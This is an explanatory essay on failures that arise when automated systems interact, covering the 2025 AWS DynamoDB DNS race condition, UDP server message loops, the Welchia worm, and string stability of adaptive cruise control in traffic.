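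## Cloud automation: the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The booksellers' and traders' programs had different owners with different interests, so it is not very surprising that they worked badly together. But in October 2025, three copies of the same program, all run by Amazon to do the same job, disabled a large part of its cloud service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage from data centres around the world. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, customers of its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours and affected 141 AWS services, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* lists Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and Ring among the platforms affected. British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website, and Gergely's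 *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that some internet-connected mattresses stopped working.

The details come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published three days after the outage, and from a talk that Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave at an Amazon conference later that year. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides an automatic transcript of the talk.

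### Planner and Enactors

Computers find each other by numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) holds records that translate names, such as a website's, into these addresses. *What is DNS?* (Jacobson, 2025) compares it to a phone book and explains that the affected servers were still running during the outage. DNS had no addresses listed for their names. When a record is empty, DNS reports a successful lookup with no addresses rather than an error.

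In each region, DynamoDB's domain name points to hundreds of load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among many servers. DNS picks a load balancer at random, favouring those with more capacity. AWS keeps adding capacity and working around failures, so it uses software to update its hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

One component, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. A second component, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect by creating a set of DNS records for it and then pointing DynamoDB's main address at them. The records of earlier plans are kept for a while, so returning to an earlier plan takes a single change. After each update, the Enactor deletes very old plans, because AWS was worried about eventually running out of records.

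AWS runs three Enactors in separate parts of the region, so that updates can continue if one part fails. All three do the same work and don't communicate with each other. Before changing an address, an Enactor must take a lock on it. If another Enactor has the lock, the first one waits and tries again. Howard says that simultaneous changes would have been safe, but AWS added the lock because its engineers found it easier to reason about changes made one at a time.

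### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then works through a list of addresses. The table follows two Enactors, A and B, with invented plan numbers:

| Step | What happens | Plan at the main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than plan 99 and starts work | 99 |
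| 2 | A repeatedly fails to get a lock and falls behind, while the Planner keeps writing plans | Newer and newer plans |
| 3 | B applies plan 150 everywhere and starts its clean-up | 150 |
| 4 | A finally gets the lock on the main address and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 100 as obsolete | None |

A's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 4, like the bank balance that one copy of a transfer program read too early. AWS also had a check when each update began, but it only confirmed that the Enactor still held the lock, which A did, and did not compare plan 100 with plan 150.

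B's clean-up identified unused plans only by age, treating any plan many generations behind as unused, which was normally correct. According to Kazuya's transcript, the designers had considered that an Enactor might briefly reinstall an older plan, which would have done no harm. They had not anticipated that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete it.

A single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten plan 150 with plan 100 in this way. AWS ran three Enactors so that the system could survive a failure, and running several at once made the race possible. The lock then made the delay worse. Howard would have expected the Enactors to fail to get the lock about equally often, but that night one of them failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

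### Why the address stayed empty

The next update should have filled the empty address almost immediately. But each update also saved the previous plan in a rollback record, so that an operator could quickly return to it. AWS had designed the update so that the main address and the rollback record either both changed or neither did. With plan 100 gone, there was no previous plan to save. The code couldn't handle that, so every update failed. Running three Enactors protects against a broken machine, but all three ran the same code and so got stuck in the same way.

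Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real bug was that the Enactors halted when the old plan was missing, and that the race only exposed it. If an operator had deleted the plan by accident, the Enactors would have halted in the same way. If the Enactors had kept running, the outage would at worst have been "momentary". The article also criticizes Amazon for not explaining why saving the old plan's name should require the old plan to exist.

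That criticism seems mostly right, and Howard agrees that the system would otherwise have recovered very quickly. "Momentary" may be slightly optimistic, because other computers store an empty DNS answer for a while, and some customers waited up to 15 minutes more after engineers repaired the record. But it took both faults to produce an outage of nearly three hours, because the second kept the address empty after the first had emptied it.

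Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five features that contributed to the outage: the extra Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS had added all five to make the system more reliable.

### Finding the race in advance

Howard says an ordinary test might run a million times without hitting the right sequence of events. A model checker is better suited to the problem because it takes a simplified description of a system and checks every order in which the steps could happen.

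Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a model of the outage from AWS's summary, with one Planner and two Enactors. The checker found a sequence that broke the rule that no Enactor may delete the plan in use. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applies plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3 while it is in use. muratbuffalo (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, adapted the model and found that the race occurred when receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up were separate steps, but not when they were treated as one uninterrupted action. In muratbuffalo's view, anyone familiar with this kind of program can foresee this result.

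Both models were built after AWS had explained what went wrong, and Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of this one. When its engineers modeled it after the outage, they found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. A model from the design stage would therefore have passed, and would have given false reassurance unless somebody kept checking it against the running code.

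### Nearly twelve more hours

DynamoDB was available again by 2:40 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because other automated systems had got into trouble while it was away. Engineers had to step in repeatedly:

| Time (Pacific) | What engineers did |
|---|---|
| 12:38 a.m. | Traced the outage, which had begun at 11:48 p.m., to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 1:15 a.m. | Got some internal services and repair tools working with temporary fixes |
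| 2:25 a.m. | Restored the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Began limiting new work and restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 5:38 a.m. | Finished switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 2:09 p.m. | Switched failover back on |

The first repair was slow partly because many of the engineers' tools needed a working Enactor. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it among hundreds of others. The plans had long random identifiers instead of simple numbers, which made the records hard to read in the middle of the night.

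The next failure was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual machines that were already running continued to run, but EC2 would not start new ones on a server without a lease.

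When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew the leases, but there were so many servers that attempts timed out before the managers could complete them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. This can go on indefinitely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 servers need leases, a manager can set up 100 a minute, and an attempt expires after 10 minutes. The manager succeeds with the first 1,000. The other 4,000 attempts expire, and 4,000 retries join the queue behind them. If an expired attempt takes as long to process as a live one, the manager needs 40 minutes to reach the first retry, which has also expired by then. If the manager accepted only 1,000 attempts at a time, it would finish in 50 minutes.

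Engineers call this a metastable failure, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* explains as a degraded state that persists after its trigger has gone. Repairing DynamoDB couldn't end it. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several fixes before limiting incoming work and restarting the managers, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual machines could now start, but the system that sends out their network settings also had a backlog, so some machines could not communicate properly until 10:36 a.m.

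This in turn disrupted the health checks for load balancers. The checking system regularly tests each machine and removes from DNS any that fail. It was bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were fine. Because a machine that failed one test might pass the next, working machines kept dropping out of service and coming back.

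The constant switching added to the checking system's workload and slowed it down. Late checks then triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service and left some applications with too few machines to handle their traffic. Once engineers disabled automatic failover, all the healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, took longest to recover. Its automation began replacing servers whose credentials had expired, which is normally sensible, but the new servers couldn't start while EC2 was impaired. Some customers' systems stayed stuck partway through replacement until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, well after the official end of the event.

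### What it cost

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated that the outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). About a week earlier, it had told Artemis that the worldwide cost might run into billions of dollars. The later estimate covers only US companies but is based on a more detailed analysis.

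CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, according to Claims Journal (2025). It thought the outage had probably affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in total. International Business Times Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* presents this range as direct losses, but insurers pay only part of the damage. Many policies pay only after a waiting period, which is typically three hours or longer in Parametrix's policies for this region. The first and worst phase of the outage lasted about two hours and 36 minutes, but Parametrix decided to add the separate periods of downtime together.

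### Checking at the moment of writing

AWS had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October. It deployed the fix to a first region on 24 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October. Howard's talk covers only DynamoDB, so these dates don't apply to the changes AWS announced for EC2 and load balancers.

The general remedy for a stale check is to make the check part of the write. In the example, A would request that DNS install plan 100 only if the plan in use has a lower number. DNS would find plan 150 in use and reject the request. A's delay wouldn't matter, because no other Enactor could act between the check and the write. Younas repaired his model similarly, by making the critical steps indivisible.

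If the number of the plan in use can only go up, B's clean-up can never delete that plan, because B deletes only plans older than one it has already applied. But operators sometimes need to return to an old plan, so the clean-up needs its own rule against deleting any plan in use, however old. B must also check for use and delete the plan in a single step. Otherwise, B could confirm that nobody is using plan 100, an operator could restore it a moment later, and B would still delete it.

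AWS could also reduce the number of plans. Howard says most new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic that weren't urgent. With fewer plans, A would never have fallen far enough behind to expose the race. Routine changes could go through a slow channel and emergencies through a fast one, though an emergency channel that AWS rarely used might fail when it was needed. The days without automation also went fairly smoothly, because AWS adds capacity well in advance and existing DNS records keep working when nobody changes them.

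A longer-term plan is to divide DynamoDB into separate units, each with its own DNS name and management system, so that one bad update can't take down a whole region. Customers would have to update the software they use to connect.

### Limits on removing capacity

AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It had added a similar safeguard after an outage in February 2017. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how an employee investigating a billing problem mistyped a command and removed far more storage servers than intended. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) quotes the company as saying that it changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and never take a subsystem below the minimum it needs.

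Such a limit works whether the bad instruction comes from a person or a program. Suppose an application has 100 machines and needs 60 to carry its traffic. If faulty health checks mark 50 healthy machines as failed, automation without a limit removes all 50, and the remaining 50 are overloaded. With a limit of 10 removals, 90 remain and customers notice nothing. But if those 50 machines really have failed, the limit keeps 40 of them in service, and about four in nine connections go to a failed machine until someone intervenes or the limit allows more removals.

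AWS also said it would limit new work in EC2 based on the queue's length and regularly test how the lease managers recover. The queue limit addresses the collapse more directly than faster managers would, because faster managers could still fall behind after a larger outage.

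## Cybersecurity: servers that keep answering each other, and a worm meant to help

In their 2017 study of Wikipedia's bots, Tsvetkova and colleagues mention cybersecurity only in the last sentence of the abstract, as one of the fields that need to understand how bots interact. In its press release, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, the University of Oxford calls the findings a warning to people who use artificial intelligence to build cybersecurity systems, a stronger claim than any in the paper.

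The introduction to the interview with Yasseri and colleagues repeats the claim, but neither Yasseri nor Floridi mentions security in his answers. Floridi comes closest when he says one may hope that Wikipedia's bots are not evidence of what more complex systems will do. The authors were guessing that the problem is general, which is reasonable, and security has better examples than the ones they gave.

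### Servers that answer each other

Many internet services do little more than answer short messages. DNS servers look up addresses, NTP servers give other computers the time, and TFTP servers hand out small files. These services commonly use UDP, which sends messages without first setting up a connection, so a server can't easily check whether the sender's address is genuine.

A server's response function gives the message it sends back for each message it receives. Write A(x) for server A's reply to message x. Servers A and B can get stuck in a message loop if

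A(x) = y and B(y) = x

Once server A receives message x from server B's address, it sends message y to B, B sends x back, and the exchange repeats. In the simplest example, two servers both answer an error message with an error message.

For *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) searched the internet for such pairs. These servers normally deal with clients, not each other, so somebody has to start the loop. An attacker can do this by sending one message with a false sender address. CISPA, the German institute where the three researchers worked, notes in its announcement *Loop DoS* that even the attacker can't stop the loop once it has started. Whoever starts a loop probably intends it, although the servers' designers did not.

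If each server sends exactly one reply to each message, the traffic stays constant. UDP doesn't resend lost messages, so a single loss ends the loop. If one message in 1,000 is lost, a loop lasts for about 1,000 messages on average. The word "infinite" in the paper's subtitle is therefore a little too strong for a real network, but an attacker can start many loops at once.

Some servers send several replies to each message. Pan and colleagues found about 1,900 of them running Chargen, an old test service that returns arbitrary characters. If one server in a pair sends two replies and the other sends one, the traffic doubles with every round trip. One message becomes 1,024 after ten round trips, unless a server or a link reaches its limit first.

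### Finding the pairs

Two million DNS servers make about two trillion pairs, too many to test one by one. Pan and colleagues instead learned each server's response function separately, then computed which pairs would keep answering each other in a loop.

For each of the three main protocols, the researchers wrote up to 30 test messages that a well-behaved server should mostly ignore, and sent them to every server on their list. Many servers replied anyway. The researchers grouped replies that differed only in details such as a transaction number, which reduced 327,841 different DNS replies to 90 common groups. They then sent samples from each group to all the servers and recorded which group each reply belonged to.

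This produces a short table for each server. Their paper illustrates the method with four imaginary servers and four kinds of message. A dash means that the server stays silent:

| Message received | A's reply | B's reply | C's reply | D's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

B and C both answer message 1 with message 1, so they loop immediately. A and C loop in two steps, because A answers 1 with 2 and C answers 2 with 1. A and D loop in four steps. A answers 1 with 2, D answers 2 with 3, A answers 3 with 4, and D answers 4 with 1. Pan and colleagues list these three pairs, but B and D also loop. B answers 1 with 1, D answers 1 with 3, B answers 3 with 4, and D answers 4 with 1.

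To find such pairs among real servers, the researchers drew a graph in which each point is a group of messages and each arrow is a reply. A closed path along which the two servers take turns replying is a possible loop. Searching for all paths of up to four steps took less than ten seconds. Anyone can learn how a server responds by sending it messages, whereas network operators can keep their routing policies private.

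The researchers then tested 100 sampled pairs for each closed path. They relayed messages between the two servers, at no more than three a second for each server, and stopped after about 25 messages. From the success rates, they estimated that 296,000 servers could take part in a loop. About 200,000 of these ran DNS, NTP or TFTP, and the rest ran six older protocols, most of which are now largely obsolete. Some servers limit how often they reply, so a pair that exchanged 25 messages might still have stopped later.

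The number of possible looping pairs of servers runs into the billions because it grows with the square of the number of servers. One group of about 75,900 time servers all answered a certain error with the same error, and those servers alone make about 2.9 billion pairs. An attacker couldn't use all the pairs at once, because each server belongs to many pairs and has limited capacity, so the number of servers is a better measure of the problem.

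### Why the hop limit does not help

The internet already has a defence against packets that would otherwise circulate endlessly. Every packet carries a number called the hop limit, or time to live, which each router lowers by one when forwarding the packet. A router that reduces the number to zero discards the packet. If a packet starts at 64 and two routers keep passing it to each other, it disappears after 64 hops at most.

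In a message loop, server A's message reaches server B with most of its hops left, and B then sends a new message with a fresh hop limit. No packet travels in a circle, so routers handle the loop as a series of ordinary deliveries.

The hop limit also leaves the causes of routing loops in place, and makes it less urgent for operators to repair them. *Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* (2025) found 141 million blocks of addresses that triggered a loop. In a typical loop, a customer's router and its provider's router send packets for unused addresses back to each other. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) found about 4.5 million devices involved in such loops, or 1.6% of those it scanned. In 15 blocks of providers' addresses that researchers had studied in 2021, the share had fallen from 11.04% to 1.43%.

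### Never answer an error with an error

Most of the loops disappear if servers never answer an error with an error. A server that receives an error message should record it or ignore it. In the first example, B would then not reply to A's error, and the exchange would end after one message.

According to Pan and colleagues, the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP already include the rule that servers should not reply to errors or to other servers' responses. Yet all the NTP and TFTP loops they found consisted of error messages. A public security notice had described the NTP loop in 2009, and many of the affected time servers were probably still running software that predated the fix. A 1996 advisory had warned about two of the older protocols. Designers could therefore have foreseen the problem, even if no one had measured it.

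The rule needs to be slightly broader than its usual wording. Some DNS servers treated another server's answer as a new question and answered it, so their loops contained ordinary answers. A server must also be able to recognise an error. In a laboratory, Pan and colleagues connected a DNS server to a TFTP server. Each mistook the other's error message for a malformed message in its own protocol and replied with another error, creating a loop. The safest rule is not to reply to anything malformed, but this makes accidental mistakes harder to diagnose.

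The rule also does not help with the oldest protocols. An Echo server returns whatever it receives, and its design does not distinguish requests from replies. The best remedy is to switch these services off.

Another defence checks port numbers, which identify the program at each end of an exchange. A client normally uses a temporary port, while a server uses a fixed one, such as 53 for DNS. A message from one server port to another is therefore suspicious, and dropping it stops a loop even between servers that use different protocols. But some time servers legitimately contact each other this way, and the check would block their messages. Rate limits are easier to introduce, though they may only slow a loop.

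The *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report* from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, recommends that an operator who discovers a loop lower the priority of the affected service, limit its rate or drop packets between the two servers. The last resort is to take the server offline.

### Repairs so far

Repairs are patchy. CERT/CC's *Implementations of UDP-based application protocols are vulnerable to network loops* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates security fixes, gives the status of 20 suppliers:

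| Supplier | Response |
|---|---|
| MikroTik | Repaired its TFTP service |
| Broadcom | Gave customers a patch for older router software; newer versions lack the faulty component |
| Microsoft | Will consider a fix for a future version of Windows |
| Cisco | Published advice on the NTP fault in 2009; the affected DNS products are at the end of their life |
| Honeywell | Only products it no longer supports are affected |
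| Zyxel | Will not patch six old firewall models |

Three more suppliers are unaffected, and the status of the other 11 is unknown. The 11 include Brother's US company, although Pan and colleagues report that Brother had confirmed the fault in its TFTP software by February 2024.

Owners of unsupported equipment have to identify it and then replace it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that scans the internet for security problems, has sent network owners lists of affected machines since March 2024. In its *Loop DoS Report*, the group also asks owners which product is involved, because a scan doesn't always reveal this. CERT/CC last revised its notice in October 2024, and neither organisation's page gives a count of the servers still affected, so the number in 2026 is unclear.

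The evidence for the weakness is strong, but nobody seems to have used the loops in an attack before the researchers announced them. GCVE's *CVE-2024-2169* (2024), a vulnerability record, includes an August 2024 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation.

### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Tsvetkova and colleagues class worms as malevolent, but the Welchia worm of 2003 appears to have been meant to help. It still did considerable harm.

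On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a patch in July, but many people hadn't installed it. Blaster often made infected computers restart repeatedly. Another worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), appeared a week later and used the same flaw. It stopped Blaster, deleted its file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then scanned for other computers to infect. Its author had programmed it to delete itself when the computer's clock reached 2004.

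On a single computer, Welchia mostly did what its author seems to have wanted, but its search for other computers caused problems. Before trying to enter a computer, it sent a ping, a short message used to check whether a machine is at an address. Every copy pinged long runs of addresses, even if other copies had already tried them. Symantec, an antivirus company, reported severe disruption inside the networks of large firms.

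Welchia's pings were 92 bytes long. If each copy sent 300 a second, a figure invented for illustration, it would produce about 0.22 megabits of traffic a second. One office computer could do this without anybody noticing, but 500 would send 110 megabits a second, more than a typical office link of the time could carry, not counting any replies.

News reports that August described trouble on the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps and delays at Air Canada, where the worm disrupted the call centre and airport check-in. On 23 September, the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants against terrorist and criminal records went down worldwide for several hours. The Associated Press reported that the department had found Welchia on its computers. These reports don't separate disruption caused by the pings from disruption caused by staff disconnecting and cleaning machines, so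 the traffic may not account for all of it.

Welchia removed Blaster and patched the vulnerability it had used, so Blaster couldn't return the same way and the two did not fight as Mathbot and FrescoBot did. The harm came from the interaction among copies of Welchia. Computers kept pinging after they were patched, so traffic was heaviest when most of the work was already done. Welchia's stopping rule depended on the date, which allowed more than four months of searching. A better rule would have depended on how many vulnerable computers a copy was still finding.

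Anyone who wrote a worm in August 2003 could easily have foreseen the flooding. That January, the Slammer worm had clogged networks around the world by scanning for more computers to infect, and it did nothing else to the ones it infected.

It is less certain that Welchia's author meant well. The author left a friendly note in the code promising that the worm would remove itself, which fits a clumsy attempt to help. A version released in February 2004 removed another worm, Mydoom, but also replaced web pages on Japanese-language systems with a political message. Even if Welchia had only been meant to help, it would still have entered and restarted computers without permission, and their owners could not choose when the patch was installed or check first that it worked with their other software.

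### Defence programs on one network

Companies now run many programs that watch a network and act on what they find, and a legitimate one can look a lot like Welchia. Suppose a scanner contacts every computer in an office to check for missing patches. An intrusion detector notices one machine contacting hundreds of others and disconnects it. The scanner can no longer finish its checks, so a third program treats the unchecked computers as unsafe and disconnects them too. The staff lose network access even though each program followed a sensible rule.

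That example is invented, and the clashes people have seen are mostly smaller. Two antivirus programs on one computer can each scan the files the other has opened, or mistake the other's virus samples for an infection. On home computers, Microsoft avoids much of this by having Windows' own antivirus program step back when the user installs another. The ranked features in Zave's telephone exchange work similarly.

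E-mail has a similar problem. Some filters open the links in incoming messages to check them, and some companies send their staff simulated phishing messages to see who clicks. If the filter opens a link first, the testing program may record that the employee clicked it. This is unfair to the employee, but it doesn't escalate, and companies can solve it by exempting the test messages from the filter.

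Pan and colleagues also found loops caused by web censorship. Some countries censor the web with filters that watch passing DNS traffic and send a forged answer when they detect a banned name. Some of these filters react to answers as well as questions, and a forged answer contains the banned name too, so one forged answer can trigger another. The two largest DNS loops in the study worked this way and involved 98,669 addresses, about nine-tenths of them in Iran. In a further test on three blocks of Iranian addresses, 98.3% of the addresses appeared to reply, although only 5.6% were on the list of known DNS servers. The filters were presumably answering for the rest, which suggests that the estimate of 296,000 is too low for loops of this kind.

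Those results come from controlled tests on live equipment, which are stronger evidence than a simulation but do not document an actual incident. The researchers did not send one protocol's messages to live servers running another, because the unexpected messages might have crashed those servers.

Large-scale scanning carries a similar risk. In the 2025 scan of IPv6 addresses, about 11,000 of the 41,000 routers involved in loops also multiplied the looping packets, so a single test packet could generate many more. *Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* therefore asks other researchers to consider limiting scans of inactive networks, and warns of "loops and unintended consequences". The team behind the scan set a hop limit of 64 on follow-up tests to reduce the load, while Welchia's author took no comparable precaution.

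In CAGE Challenge 4, a 2024 research competition, five programs defended different parts of a simulated military network. A program could block traffic from another part of the network to keep an intruder out, but the block might also stop ordinary users from working. Because the whole team lost points when that happened, entrants could train their programs to take account of one another. Security tools that a company buys from different makers usually have no shared score, and their makers may not have tested them together.

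## Driverless and driver-assisted cars on a shared road

The 2017 Wikipedia study mentions autonomous vehicles alongside cybersecurity, and the Oxford Internet Institute's press release also warns people building such vehicles. In the release, Yasseri says that an automated car will drive differently on a German autobahn than in the Tuscan hills, as an example of how the same technology can lead to different outcomes in different cultures.

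The comparison between an autobahn and a hill road isn't a very good example, because the roads also differ in width, bends and speed limits. It also concerns one car in two places rather than two cars meeting. Tsvetkova and colleagues make the point more carefully in the paper, writing that people design both the bots and their surroundings, and that human artifacts embody human culture. The distance a car keeps from the one ahead is one such design choice, and drivers may well find the same distance timid in one place and pushy in another. But the Wikipedia data offer little support for a cultural effect, since the German and Portuguese bots differed mainly in how much they edited.

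The comparison between bots and cars has other limits. Mathbot and FrescoBot could undo each other's edits, but a car can only react to another car's movements, so the main danger on the road is a feedback loop rather than conflicting rules. Cars also react within about a second, whereas Wikipedia's bots typically took a month to respond, which left time for somebody to write to a bot's developer.

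Roads already have the kind of shared rules that Floridi called for in the interview with Yasseri and colleagues. Traffic law requires every driver to keep a safe distance, yet a line of cars that all do so can still form a traffic jam.

### Keeping a set gap

Adaptive cruise control is the most common form of automated driving, and researchers have measured its effects on other cars unusually well. The driver chooses a speed and a following gap. The car holds that speed on an empty road and slows down to keep the gap when it catches up with another vehicle.

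Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe the gap-keeping rule with an equation:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here η is the gap the car would keep at a standstill, and T is a time gap, so the car aims to be η + T × speed behind the one ahead. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. For one of the cars they tested, on its closest setting, η was about 8 metres and T about 0.82 seconds, so at 50 mph (22.4 metres a second) it would aim for a gap of about 26 metres. The full model also includes a delay of up to a second, because the sensors and their software take time to register what the car ahead is doing.

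When a car slows down slightly, the car behind reacts late and may be too close by the time it has matched the new speed. If so, it must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to reopen the gap, so its speed drops further than the first car's did. The next car responds to this larger drop in the same way and slows down even more.

A line of cars is string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car. A dip in speed can be treated as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Let Γ(ω) be the size of the follower's oscillation at frequency ω, divided by the size of the oscillation in the car ahead. The line is string stable if

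|Γ(ω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

The condition has to hold at every frequency because an oscillation that grows even slightly from car to car becomes large in a long enough line. If each car multiplies an oscillation by 1.1, ten cars multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and a 5 mph dip becomes a 13 mph one. With a factor of 0.9, the same dip shrinks to less than 2 mph after ten cars. This factor works like loop gain, except that on an open road the disturbance travels back along the line and doesn't return to the car that started it.

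If we leave out the delay, the equation for acceleration gives

|Γ(ω)|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

This is at most one at every frequency if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

If the car keeps the same distance at every speed, T is zero, so the left side is also zero and no choice of k₁ and k₂ will make the line stable. A gap that grows with speed can make it stable, but only if the gap is long enough or the car responds strongly enough.

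### Road tests of cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two unnamed manufacturers. They couldn't read the cruise-control software, so they had each car follow another that sped up and slowed down in a set pattern, and found the values of k₁, k₂, T, η and the delay that best reproduced what the car did. They did this for each car's closest and widest following settings, and all 14 combinations of car and setting were string unstable.

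None of them came close to being stable. With the published values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, but stability requires 2. The delay, which this condition leaves out, makes them even less stable.

The researchers then checked one of the models on the road. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph with cruise control on its closest setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each following car braked harder than the one ahead, and the drop in speed grew by an average of about 23% per car. The last car slowed by about 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The real cars were less stable than the fitted model had predicted, since in the model the last car slowed only to just under 34 mph.

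A string-unstable car can amplify some disturbances and damp others. With the delay included, the fitted values for this car imply that it damps oscillations with periods shorter than about 19 seconds and amplifies slower ones. Oscillations with a period of about 35 seconds grow the most, by 28% per car. This may help explain an apparently contradictory result in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019). Their test car, a 2015 luxury electric model, was string unstable, yet their calculations showed that moderately long lines of such cars could still damp some disturbances.

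A longer gap would help, but the road would carry fewer cars. With the same k₁ and k₂ and no delay, the car from the road test would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable. At 50 mph, if each car is 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 2,600 cars an hour with the original gap and fewer than 1,200 with the longer one. A stronger response to speed differences avoids this loss of capacity, but passengers would feel more of the braking. Cars could also signal by radio when they brake, which removes much of the delay, but the cars in these tests had no such link.

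A European test campaign led by Biagio Ciuffo, published in 2021, also found string instability in commercial systems, so the result isn't limited to two manufacturers. It is less clear that cruise control makes traffic worse. People also amplify disturbances, and Gunter and colleagues warn that these systems might still do better than human drivers, a comparison they left for later work. Their road test was also harsh, because it used a line of identical cars on the closest following setting. On most roads, cars with cruise control are mixed with cars that people drive in many different ways.

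### One controlled car on a ring

A car with a different rule can have the opposite effect. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They were repeating an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, which had shown that ordinary drivers on such a track produce traffic waves even without a junction, lane change or accident. On a ring, the disturbance comes back to the car that started it, so the line of cars is a feedback loop.

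The researchers told the drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up if a gap opened. Waves appeared in all three runs after one to three minutes. One car then changed how it drove. In the first run, a program called FollowerStopper held this car at a speed an observer had chosen, and slowed it only when it got too close to the car ahead. In the second, a trained human driver tried to do the same. In the third, a different program calculated what speed to hold by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about the time it took to drive one lap.

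The controlled car is meant to cover the same distance as the one ahead without copying its stops and starts. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 10 metres a second and 10 seconds at 4. The controlled car drives at a steady 7. It falls 30 metres further behind in the fast phase and catches up again in the slow one, so the wave does not reach the drivers behind it.

| Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
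|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| Program using the average speed | −55% | −28% | −3% |

These figures cover all the cars on the track, and variation means the standard deviation of their speeds. They somewhat overstate the improvement, because they compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control. The benefit to traffic flow is also doubtful. In the FollowerStopper run, the most cars passed per hour after the program was switched off, and in the third run the flow fell slightly.

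There is better evidence that the controlled car calmed the waves. When the trained driver went back to ordinary driving, the variation in speed returned almost to its earlier level, which suggests that the other drivers had not simply improved with practice. The chosen speed also mattered. When the researchers set FollowerStopper to 8 metres a second, slightly faster than the traffic, its car kept catching up and having to slow down, and the wave came back. The wave faded again when they reduced the speed to 7.5 metres a second.

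A person could also calm the traffic, so the effect depended on the rule the car followed, not on automation. Ordinary cruise control is designed to keep a set gap, so it passes on changes in speed from the traffic ahead, while FollowerStopper lets the gap vary and keeps the car's speed steady. Both are simple programs that use much the same measurements.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

Cars on a single-lane ring cannot overtake. To test the method on a real road, a group including several of the same researchers sent 100 controlled cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest field test of automated cars designed to smooth traffic as of 2023.

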